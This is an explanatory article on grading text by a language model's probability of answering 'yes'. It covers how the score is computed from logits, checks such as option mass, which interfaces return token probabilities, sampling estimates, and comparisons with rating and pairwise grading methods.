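# Grading text by a language model's probability of answering yes

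## What it means to grade by the probability of yes

Grading by the probability of yes means asking a language model a yes/no question about a text and using the probability it gives to "yes" as the text's score. Researchers have used such scores to rank search results, flag threats, check pictures against their captions and choose between solutions to maths problems.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice can be frozen and how long it keeps in the freezer. The chatbot responds, "Yes, let it cool first and then freeze it in a sealed container," which answers only the first question. A second model then receives the user's message, the response, and the question "Does this response answer the user's question? Answer Yes or No." It assigns a probability of 0.67 to "Yes" and 0.33 to "No", so the response scores 0.67. A language model used this way, together with its prompt, is a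 grader, and the 0.67 is its yes-probability. Strictly, the yes-probability is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", but here that total is 1.

A score of 0.67 comes from a model's prediction of the next word. Nothing in that computation makes it mean "two-thirds of an answer", so finding out what it means requires checking it against something else.

### From logits to a score

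A language model predicts how a text continues. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", and the rest to other words. The full set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Capitals and attached spaces matter, so "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens.

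The model processes the whole prompt and produces one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that for the rice response, "Yes" has a logit of 12.71, "No" has 12.00, and every other token has a far lower logit. Only the gap of 0.71 between "Yes" and "No" matters. Since *e* to the power 0.71 is about 2.03, "Yes" is about twice as probable as "No", and its probability is 2.03 / 3.03, or about 0.67.

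To print an answer, the software has to pick one token. If it always picks the most probable one, it prints "Yes" every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it prints "Yes" in about 67 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and raising it makes the draw more random. With the same logits, the probability of "Yes" is about 0.80 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.59 at temperature 2.

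Suppose a better response also gives a storage time, and the grader's probability of "Yes" for it is 0.97. "Yes" is the most probable token for both responses, so keeping only the printed word loses the difference between them. Reading the distribution recovers that difference in one call. Counting printed answers over random draws would also recover it, but would take many draws. With twenty, the estimate for the rice response would typically be off by about 0.1.

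*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows how much printed verdicts lose in practice. Twelve models rated responses to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, and each rating was sampled ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent models repeated their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Ties were also common. On the five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were tied. These are sampled ratings, not yes-probabilities, but a printed yes or no has only two levels, so it is unlikely to tie less often.

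This method assumes that the model puts its probability on "Yes" and "No". A model trained only on web text just continues the text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin show an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, about gravity. Such a model might follow the rice question with another question and leave little probability for either answer. To address this, developers use instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on a large collection of instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to predict the response given the instruction. Most chat models have had this training and other further training as well.

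Layout can partly serve the same purpose in a model without instruction tuning. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) asked such models yes/no questions, with "Question:" before each question and "Answer:" after it. When they removed the labels, accuracy fell sharply for almost every model they tested.

### One text, two texts, or a text and a reference

The rice grader scores one text at a time, while a pairwise grader compares two responses and picks the better one. If both responses are useless, a pairwise grader can still pick the less bad one, but its verdict won't show that both are useless. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists yes/no questions, numerical scores, pairwise comparisons and multiple choice as the main ways to prompt a grader. It notes that yes/no questions often serve as intermediate checks, such as deciding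 whether a draft needs more revision.

A separate choice is whether to give the grader a reference answer. With one, the question might become "Does this response agree with the reference answer?", and the grader mostly has to compare two texts. Without one, it has to recall or work out what a good answer would contain. That is easy for the rice response, but it may be the hardest part of grading a proof or a medical summary. A grader that cannot solve the problem itself may still give yes a high probability.

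### Checking scores against labels

Auditors usually test a grader by comparing its scores with labels that people have given the same texts. Three measures are common, and they are used to check different things.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two responses that answer the question score 0.9 and 0.6, and two that don't answer it score 0.7 and 0.2, the response that answers the question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

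Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and actual outcomes. If the scores are calibrated, about seventy of every hundred responses that score 0.7 will answer the question. Halving every score in the AUROC example would leave the AUROC at 0.75, because the order would not change, but any calibration would be lost. The two can also improve separately. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) asked models to judge their own answers and found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC.

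Kappa compares labels, so the auditor first has to convert the scores to labels with a threshold, such as counting any score above 0.5 as a yes. It measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the grader and a person agree on 80 texts out of 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. The subtraction matters most when one answer dominates. Two raters who each say yes 90% of the time without regard to the text will agree on about 82% of texts, but their kappa will be about 0.

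### Early uses of the probability

Search systems used this idea before anyone applied it to chatbots. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020) describes a version of the T5 language model trained to produce "true" or "false" for a query and a document. The system ranked search results by the probability of "true", computed from the logits of those two words alone. Ranking by the raw logit of "true" instead gave retrieval scores close to zero, an early sign that a small change in how the score is calculated can ruin the ranking.

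Schick and colleagues tested whether models could recognise unpleasant text from a description alone, without training them for the task. They asked questions such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and used the probability of yes to classify the text. For each of six attributes, they took 20,000 generated sentences, half of them the most likely and half the least likely to have the attribute according to Perspective API, an automated toxicity-scoring service. The smallest model did no better than chance. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 87.3%. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy on ordinary text, since sentences from the two extremes are easier to separate.

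Kadavath and colleagues had a model grade its own answers. The model answered a question and was then shown its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gave to "(A) True", which they called P(True), served as its confidence in the answer. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it became a usable filter, and the answers that their 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers in general. They suspect that a model has more trouble catching its own mistakes than other people's because its own are, by construction, mistakes it rates as plausible.

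*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022) introduced UniEval, a model trained to grade writing. It has one yes/no question for each quality, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the probability of yes is the score for that quality. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) asked models for a rating from 1 to 5 and computed an expected rating by weighting each digit by its probability. They did this to avoid ties, because models printed whole numbers, and often the same one. On a set of news summaries, the weighting raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. OpenAI did not expose GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling twenty ratings per summary. UniEval, a much smaller model, reached 0.474 on the same summaries,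 ahead of GPT-3.5 and behind GPT-4.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a picture matches its description by the probability of "Yes" as the answer to "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The usual metric, CLIPScore, compares a numerical summary of the picture with one of the text and has trouble distinguishing "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a test built from pairs of easily confused captions, CLIPScore got 7.8% of items fully right, compared with 16.7% for chance and 85.5% for people. Lin and colleagues reported scores two to five times higher with their method than with metrics like CLIPScore. *DEPICT*, an image metric from October 2026, uses their question almost word for word as one of its components.

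The largest gains came from training a model to grade. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about solutions to maths problems, then used the probability of yes to pick the best of several candidate solutions. This selection method raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 73% to 93.4%. Mahan and colleagues independently developed a similar method at about the same time, according to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025).

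That result belongs to a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and averages the yes-probability over 32 separate pieces of reasoning. One published example shows why the reasoning helps. A man cancels a $60 cable package and pays for three streaming services at $10 each, two of them with a 20% discount. The proposed solution treats $10 as the combined price of the two discounted services and concludes that he saves $42, when the right figure is $34. A conventional verifier, which outputs a score without writing anything, gave this wrong solution 0.999, while the reasoning version gave it 0.0015.

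None of these numbers applies directly to the rice grader. Nobody trained it to judge responses, so it is closer to the models of Schick and colleagues than to a specialised verifier. Zhang and colleagues found that graders that were only prompted usually did worse than trained ones on reasoning problems. A prompted grader is also the easiest kind to build, and existing software supports it. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* recommends using token probabilities to measure confidence in a classification and to set thresholds.

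### Repeatable, well ordered, and about the right thing

The score of 0.67 should be repeatable for a fixed model and prompt, since it involves no random sampling. But it may partly reflect how the question is phrased. A rewording with the same meaning, such as "Has the user's question been answered?", might give 0.58 or 0.81.

A repeatable score doesn't help if it ranks responses in the wrong order. A program that counted commas would always give the same response the same score, but that score wouldn't depend on what the response said about rice. The builder needs half-answers to score below full answers and above irrelevant ones, and checking this requires labelled texts and a measure such as AUROC.

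A score can have a good AUROC and still not be valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is named after. Suppose the complete responses in the test set are also the long ones. A grader that rewards length will order that set very well, but will score long responses too highly when they dodge the question. The labels can also be inaccurate. Schick and colleagues measured agreement with Perspective API, but note that its toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human judgements on a small sample of texts. A grader could match such labels perfectly and still differ noticeably from what people consider toxic.

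## Reading the score from the model's next-token probabilities

In the rice example, "Yes" and "No" had all the probability between them. A real model spreads its answer over several spellings of each word and leaves some probability for tokens that mean neither. A program can turn that distribution into a score in five steps:

1. Write the grading question as a user message and apply the model's chat template, the layout of markers that surrounded each message in its training. The prompt must end with the marker that opens the model's reply.
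2. Run the model once and take its distribution for the next token. It doesn't need to generate any text.
3. List every token that counts as yes or no, including versions with capitals and with a leading space.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group.
5. Divide the yes total by the sum of the two totals.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) give code for this procedure in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked models whether they agreed with statements such as "A ball is round" rather than having them grade text, but they read the answer in the same way. For the open model DBRX, their code adds up the probabilities of 16 tokens for yes and 30 for no. They instruct the model to start its answer with "yes" or "no", and ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence it.

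Let *q*(*v*) be the probability that the reply starts with token *v*, and let *Y* and *N* be the sets of tokens that count as yes and no. The option mass *m* and the yes-probability *s* are

$$m = \sum_{v \in Y} q(v) + \sum_{v \in N} q(v), \qquad s = \frac{\sum_{v \in Y} q(v)}{m}$$

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for a response:

| First token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
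| Yes | 0.55 | −0.598 |
| yes | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| No | 0.28 | −1.273 |
| no | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| All others | 0.10 | |

The yes total is 0.60 and the no total is 0.30, so the option mass is 0.90 and the yes-probability is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.667. The yes total by itself partly reflects how often the model answers in the requested form. If the model still favoured yes by two to one but the option mass were 0.75, the yes total would fall to 0.50 and the yes-probability would stay at 0.667.

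Most interfaces return log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms shown in the last column. The program has to convert them back to probabilities before adding them. Adding the logarithms for "Yes" and "yes" multiplies the two probabilities, which gives 0.0275 instead of 0.60.

The same two totals also give the log-odds:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{\sum_{v \in Y} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in N} q(v)} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

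The log-odds here are ln 2, or 0.693. Log-odds of zero mean that yes and no are equally likely, and negative log-odds mean that no is more likely. When only one token counts towards each answer, the log-odds equal the yes token's logit minus the no token's logit.

Log-odds are most useful when the probability of yes is close to 0 or 1. Yes-probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 look almost the same, but the probability of no is one in 50 for the first and one in 500 for the second. Their log-odds are 3.89 and 6.21. Many scores are this close to 0 or 1. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own solutions to maths problems. Between 68% and 96% of the yes-probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problem set.

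Log-odds also magnify small errors when the yes-probability is near 0 or 1. If the total probability of no should be 0.002 and the program misses a spelling that accounts for half of it, the yes-probability rises by only 0.001, but the log-odds rise by 0.69.

### Option mass as a check on the format

Suppose another grader gives "As" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" 0.03 and "No" 0.01. Its yes-probability is 0.75, which is higher than the score in the table. But its option mass is only 0.04, so it would start with yes or no once in 25 replies. It would probably open with something like "As an AI model I cannot", which Nguyen and colleagues give as an example of a model avoiding the question. They discarded such tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The rescaled score doesn't show whether yes and no held 96% of the original probability or 4%, so a program should always store the option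 mass with the score.

The option mass also limits how wrong the score can be. Suppose the model finished every possible reply and a person sorted them all into yes and no. If the person sorted every reply that starts with yes as a yes, and every reply that starts with no as a no, the share of yes replies would be at least the yes total and at most the yes total plus the probability outside the option mass. For the table above, that range is 0.60 to 0.70. For the grader whose most likely first token is "As", it is 0.03 to 0.99, so the score of 0.75 is nearly useless.

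The minimum acceptable combined probability of yes and no depends on how the builder will use the score. Someone who only needs to know whether the score is above 0.5 can accept the response in the table, because its whole range, 0.60 to 0.70, is above 0.5, but someone ranking texts that differ by 0.05 can't be sure of the order. A minimum of 0.9 is a reasonable starting point, since it keeps the range to 0.1 or less. Below that, the builder should check the most probable other tokens and reject the score if they begin refusals, explanations or anything else that leaves the answer unclear.

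Builders should record a rejected score as missing, since a 0 or a 0.5 would look like a real result. They should also count the rejections for each kind of text. If a grader mostly refuses to judge medical responses, dropping its refusals removes most of those responses from the test.

Option mass is worth checking across a whole dataset as well as text by text. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on yes/no questions, plots the total probability that models gave to yes-like and no-like tokens. A low average usually points to a problem with the prompt or the chat template, while a few low values among high ones point to something in those texts.

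A high option mass shows only that the model is using the requested format. A grader that picked yes or no at random would have an option mass of 1. Builders can also raise it artificially. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, describes a setting that can add as much as 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same amount to every yes and no token pushes the option mass towards 1 without changing the ratio between them, so the check no longer works. Software that only allows the model to print yes or no also makes the check useless.

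### Which tokens to count

If a program left the capitalized "No" out of its count for the distribution in the table, it would compute a no total of 0.02 and a yes-probability of 0.60 / 0.62, or 0.97. The builder would notice the error because the option mass would drop to 0.62.

The token for "Yes" can include a leading space, which is easy to miss. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", many models continue with " Yes", where the space is part of the token. After the marker that opens a reply, they use "Yes" without the space. Some vocabularies also have no single token for "YES" and build it from pieces such as "Y" and "ES". The program then has to read the probability of "Y", read the probability of "ES" after it, and multiply the two.

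A score can also include the probability of too many tokens. Gulati and Wunder tried a rule that accepted any token starting like "no", and found that it matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including " not" and " November". They compared this kind of matching with an exact list of verdict tokens on six combinations of model and problem set. The largest change in AUROC was about 0.001, from 0.6956 to 0.6946. The extra tokens did little harm because these models put almost all their probability on the verdict words.

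That result is reassuring for graders with a high option mass, but less so for others. A model that tends to explain its answers may well start with "Note", "Nothing" or "Not", and the loose rule would count all of them as no. AUROC would also stay the same if the loose rule lowered every score without changing their order, but a fixed threshold would then reject more texts. It is safer to use an exact list and check which other tokens have noticeable probability. If "Not" is among them, the builder has to decide whether "Not entirely" counts as a no.

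### When the answer does not come first

Some replies start with "The response", a line break, a bracket or a passage of reasoning, so the distribution for the first token reveals little about the answer. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to start with yes or no. The builder can also prefill the opening of the reply, such as "Answer:", and have the model continue from there. A third option is to let the model write its reply, find the yes or no in it, and use the next-token distribution at that position.

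A program can also read the wrong position without raising an error. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the reply, the model may be predicting more of the user's message. If the software processes several prompts together and fills the shorter ones with blank tokens at the end, the last position in a short prompt is a blank. In both cases, a low option mass will often reveal the mistake.

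Gulati and Wunder had a related problem when they ran each prompt a second time to record the model's internal activity at the moment of the verdict. A different tokenizer or prefilled opening would have shifted that position without any visible sign. Their program now stops if it can't reproduce the original prompt. They also recalculated every yes-probability and compared it with the value stored during the first run, which revealed an outdated file that their other checks had missed. A builder can add both checks with little extra work by storing the exact tokens of each prompt along with its score.

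### Interfaces that return only the top 20 tokens

OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and sometimes fewer. If no spelling of "no" is on the list, its probability is small but still above zero, and each missing token is at most as probable as the last one listed. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.97, the twentieth token has 0.0001, and the program accepts four spellings of "no". Those four total at most 0.0004, so the yes-probability is at least 0.9996. This bound is enough to compare the score with a threshold, but not to rank two texts whose lists are both missing "no".

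Gulati and Wunder tested how much this limit matters by recalculating their scores from only the top 20 or top 40 tokens of the full distributions. AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations. When neither yes nor no was on the shortened list, they used a score of 0.5. This happened for at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any combination, and never in four of the six. For a yes/no question that the model answers in the right format, 20 tokens are enough. If both words are missing, however, a grader used in practice should reject the score, because 0.5 would make an unreadable reply look like a borderline one.

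### Small differences between runs

Reading a probability involves no random draw, but the result can still vary slightly between runs. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, and the order affects how the sum is rounded. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the available values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart, so a logit of 12.71 has to become 12.6875 or 12.75. If the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits grows by 1/16, a yes-probability of 0.667 becomes 0.680.

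Rounding also produces ties. Among 1,319 scores from Gemma 3 on grade-school maths problems, Gulati and Wunder found only 144 different values, the most common of which appeared 64 times. They also report that only about 47% of written outputs were identical from one run to the next, even when the software always chose the most probable token. That figure overstates the problem for a yes-probability, because a long solution can change completely after one point where two tokens are almost equally probable, while a grader's score depends on a single position.

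Commercial services add further variation. Through a setting that is now deprecated, OpenAI makes a "best effort" to sample repeatably, but it does not guarantee identical results. It advises developers to monitor a fingerprint in each response that shows when its systems have changed. A practical test is to score the same fifty texts several times and see how much each text's score varies. If repeated scores differ by 0.01, a text at 0.505 is not reliably above a threshold of 0.5.

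### Which interfaces return probabilities in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the full next-token distribution at every position, including after the model has reasoned. Commercial interfaces return less of this information, and often return no probabilities for the strongest models.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities. For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the request for log probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. They can do so in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A grader built on any of these models therefore cannot both reason and give a readable yes-probability. In October, OpenAI launched a separate Decisions API, which returns typed answers instead of ordinary text.

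Google's support for log probabilities is less clear. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, but users have since reported losing them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user says requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly began to fail with a message that the models did not support the feature. Another user replied that it had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too. A third user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still got them from 2.5 Flash. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another user's post, reports that Google's newer interface lacks the relevant settings. These users' accounts partly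 conflict, so anyone planning a grader on Gemini should send a test request first.

Nguyen and colleagues could not get probabilities from Anthropic's Claude 3 or Mistral-Large. Both models date from early 2024, so builders should check the documentation for current ones. Checking again before any upgrade is also worthwhile, because Google's users lost access to probabilities without warning.

### Estimating the score by repeated sampling

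Without token probabilities, a builder can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If *k* of *n* usable replies are yes, the estimate is *k*/*n*, and its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true probability. For *p* = 0.67 and 20 samples, this is the square root of 0.2211 / 20, or about 0.105. With 50 samples it falls to 0.066, and with 128, the most that OpenAI allows in one request, to 0.042. Reaching 0.01 would take more than 2,200 samples. Every extra sample costs money, especially if the model reasons each time.

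Nguyen and colleagues used 23 samples per question for Claude 3 and Mistral-Large, to match the average number of people who had rated each statement. They used 50 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 48 for GPT-5, whose reasoning they could not turn off. At *p* = 0.67, the standard error would be 0.098 with 23 samples, 0.066 with 50 and 0.068 with 48. Errors of this size are tolerable when averaging over thousands of statements, as they did, but large for judging one response. If two texts have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.60 and each is sampled 20 times, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.15, about twice the difference itself.

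Sampling works worst when the yes-probability is near 0 or 1. A response with a yes-probability of 0.97 will get 20 yeses in 20 samples more than half the time, and one at 0.99 will do so about 82% of the time, so the two often tie with an estimate of 1. That estimate also makes the log-odds infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count, so 20 yeses and zero noes give log-odds of ln(20.5 / 0.5), or about 3.7.

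Sampling one answer per text, as most people do when they ask for a verdict, loses the most information. Gulati and Wunder compared the one-word verdict with the yes-probability behind it. The verdict's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.70, and the yes-probability's was between 0.70 and 0.87. The yes-probability's AUROC was higher by at least 0.14 in every combination.

For sampling to estimate the right quantity, the temperature has to be 1, because any other setting changes the probabilities. Refusals and other unusable replies also need a separate count. Leaving them out of *n* corresponds to dividing by the option mass, and the share of usable replies estimates that mass.

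For a model that reasons first, the answer also depends on which piece of reasoning it happens to write. Its overall probability of yes is an average over all of them:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

Here *r* is one possible piece of reasoning. Counting the yes answers in a sample estimates this average. With an open model, the builder can instead read the yes-probability after each piece of reasoning and average those, as Zhang and colleagues did with 32 pieces. This is never less precise on average than counting, but the gain can be small. Suppose 70% of the pieces of reasoning favour yes and give a yes-probability of 0.95, while the rest give 0.05. The overall probability is 0.68. With 20 pieces of reasoning, the standard error is 0.104 for counting answers and 0.092 for averaging probabilities. Most of the uncertainty comes from variation in the reasoning, which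 only more samples will reduce.

### Asking the model to write a number

A substitute that needs only one call is to ask the model, "How likely is it that this response answers the user's question? Reply with a number from 0 to 100." This works through any interface and lets the model reason before it answers.

However, the model generates this number as ordinary text, so it need not match the yes-probability. The same grader can write 85 for a response to which it gives a yes-probability of 0.67. Ties are also likely to return, since Liu and colleagues found that models asked for ratings often printed the same rating. Separate testing is needed to check whether responses marked 85 answer the question 85% of the time.

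Anyone who switches scoring methods partway through a project needs to rescore the earlier texts, because a threshold chosen for one method may not suit another. Mixed scores are easy to miss, since the probability of yes, the share of sampled answers that are yes, and a score the model writes as a number can all be put on a scale from 0 to 1.

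## Choosing between a yes-probability, a numerical rating and a comparison

A builder who can read token probabilities doesn't have to ask a yes/no question. The table uses invented numbers to show five ways to grade the response that says cooked rice can be frozen but doesn't say how long it keeps.

| Method | What the grader does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability | Answers "Does this response answer the user's question?" | 0.67 |
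| Printed rating | Writes a whole number from 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Expected rating | Gives 5 a probability of 0.30, 6 a probability of 0.45 and 7 a probability of 0.25 | 5.95 |
| Comparison | Chooses between this response and one that also gives a storage time | 0.10 for this response |
| Checklist | Answers "Does it say whether cooked rice can be frozen?" and "Does it say how long frozen rice keeps?" | 0.98 and 0.04, mean 0.51 |

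A printed rating works through any interface but often produces ties. Suppose a grader gives the fuller of two responses probabilities of 0.45 for a rating of 6, 0.40 for 7 and 0.15 for 8. It prints 6 for both responses, although the expected rating is 6.70 for the fuller one and 5.95 for the other.

A numerical scale has middle ratings for partial answers. A yes/no question has no middle option, so a yes-probability of 0.67 could mean that the response is a partial answer or that the grader is unsure whether it is a full one. However, a yes/no question only requires the builder to define one boundary, between yes and no, instead of ten levels.

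Comparing responses requires no scale, but it only shows which one is better. To find out which part of a response is missing, a grader can use a checklist, but someone has to write the items.

### Seven models on the same benchmarks

Girrbach and colleagues tested three of these methods on seven open models. Five were general models: Phi-4, two sizes of Qwen3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. The other two, Selene-1 70B and Prometheus 2 7B, were trained specifically to judge responses. The yes/no prompt asked whether a response was a "GOOD" answer, defined as relevant, helpful, correct, safe and so on. The score was the raw probability of "yes", not divided by the total probability of the answer options.

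Ten of the benchmarks consist of pairs of responses in which a person or GPT-4 preferred one. Each method scored the two responses separately, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. Seven other sets of labels contain ratings from 1 to 5 by people or GPT-4. For these, Girrbach and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between scores and ratings, which is 1 when they lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

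| Grader | Accuracy: yes-probability | Accuracy: expected rating | Accuracy: printed 1–10 | Correlation: yes-probability | Correlation: expected rating | Correlation: printed 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
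| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.03 | none | 0.36 |

Two details of the set-up affect the printed ratings. The models wrote feedback before printing a rating, while the other two scores came from a single token, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of written reasoning. Girrbach and colleagues also broke ties at random, so a grader that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on the other 50% gets an accuracy of about 65%.

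On pairs, the expected rating was the best method for Phi-4, Llama and Selene, and the yes-probability was best for all three Qwen models. Excluding Prometheus, accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 for the yes-probability and from 0.57 to 0.82 for the expected rating. The yes-probability is therefore the safer choice for an untested model, but the expected rating is worth trying if labelled texts are available to test it.

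The same pattern appeared when Girrbach and colleagues had the graders rank 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their rankings with GPT-5-mini's. For Llama, the rank correlation with GPT-5-mini was 0.45 using the expected rating, 0.31 using the yes-probability and 0.30 using the printed rating. For Qwen3 14B, it was −0.15 using the expected rating and 0.41 using the yes-probability.

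The way Qwen splits numbers into tokens may explain its failures more simply than poorly calibrated probabilities, the cause Girrbach and colleagues give. Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, so "10" starts with the token "1", while Llama 3 and Phi-4 have a single token for "10". If a program reads only the first token, a response that Qwen would rate 9 or 10 with equal probability gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 instead of 9.5, and ranks below a response that would certainly get a 9.

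This would explain why Qwen3 32B was right on fewer than half the pairs in five of the ten benchmarks. Random errors would bring its accuracy down to 0.5, but not below. A scale that ends at 9 avoids the problem.

Prometheus failed for a different reason. Its developers had trained it to write feedback followed by a rating, and it did not follow prompts that asked for one token. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so its accuracy of 0.07 suggests that most pairs produced no usable scores. Checking the option mass on the first few texts would probably have revealed this. The model's internal activations did contain information about quality, since a small classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained on them reached 0.73.

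### Why saturation lowers the correlation but not the ranking

For five of the six working graders, the yes-probability correlated clearly less well with the 1–5 ratings than the printed rating did. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that most of the yes-probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

| Human rating | Log-odds | Yes-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 |
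| 3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.999999 |

The yes-probability puts all five responses in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy and rank correlation are perfect. But it rises by 0.76 between the first two responses and by only 0.00005 between the last two, while the human rating rises by 1 each time. Because the points are far from a straight line, the Pearson correlation is about 0.77. Replacing the yes-probabilities with their log-odds raises it to exactly 1.

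Log-odds always rise with the yes-probability, so switching to them can't change the ranking. It also can't separate two scores that rounding has already made equal. Unlike switching to log-odds, multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding a constant always preserves the Pearson correlation, because these changes are linear.

Real log-odds won't be this well spaced. Human ratings stop at 5, so two excellent responses can both get a 5 while their log-odds are 10 and 14. In such data, log-odds may correlate worse with the ratings than yes-probabilities do. A builder who needs scores that track a rating scale should calculate both correlations on labelled texts. One who only needs a ranking should report a rank correlation, which is the same for log-odds and yes-probabilities.

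Phi-4 ordered 76% of pairs correctly by yes-probability and 80% by expected rating. Saturation alone doesn't change the order of scores, so it can't explain all of the yes-probability's losses. For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, asking for a rating seems to have produced better information about quality as well as a more convenient spread of scores.

### The mean rating, with and without written reasoning

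Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected rating with the most likely rating, which is what a model prints when it always picks the most probable token. They used GPT-4o and three small open models, a scale from 1 to 9, and two sets of response pairs with human preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The models scored responses one at a time, scored two in one prompt, or chose between two. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, counting each combination of model, format, prompt and group of test items as a separate case.

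Much of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean rating chose the right response in 72% of those. A longer scale did not reliably reduce ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 35% to 24%.

The best length for a printed scale also depends on the measure of grading quality. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a 0–5 scale gave the closest agreement with human ratings in most cases. In Girrbach and colleagues' test, however, the graders ordered pairs slightly better on a 1–10 scale than on a 1–5 scale.

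In this test, Prometheus 2's expected ratings ordered 75.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, so its failure under the other prompts shouldn't count against reading its probabilities in general.

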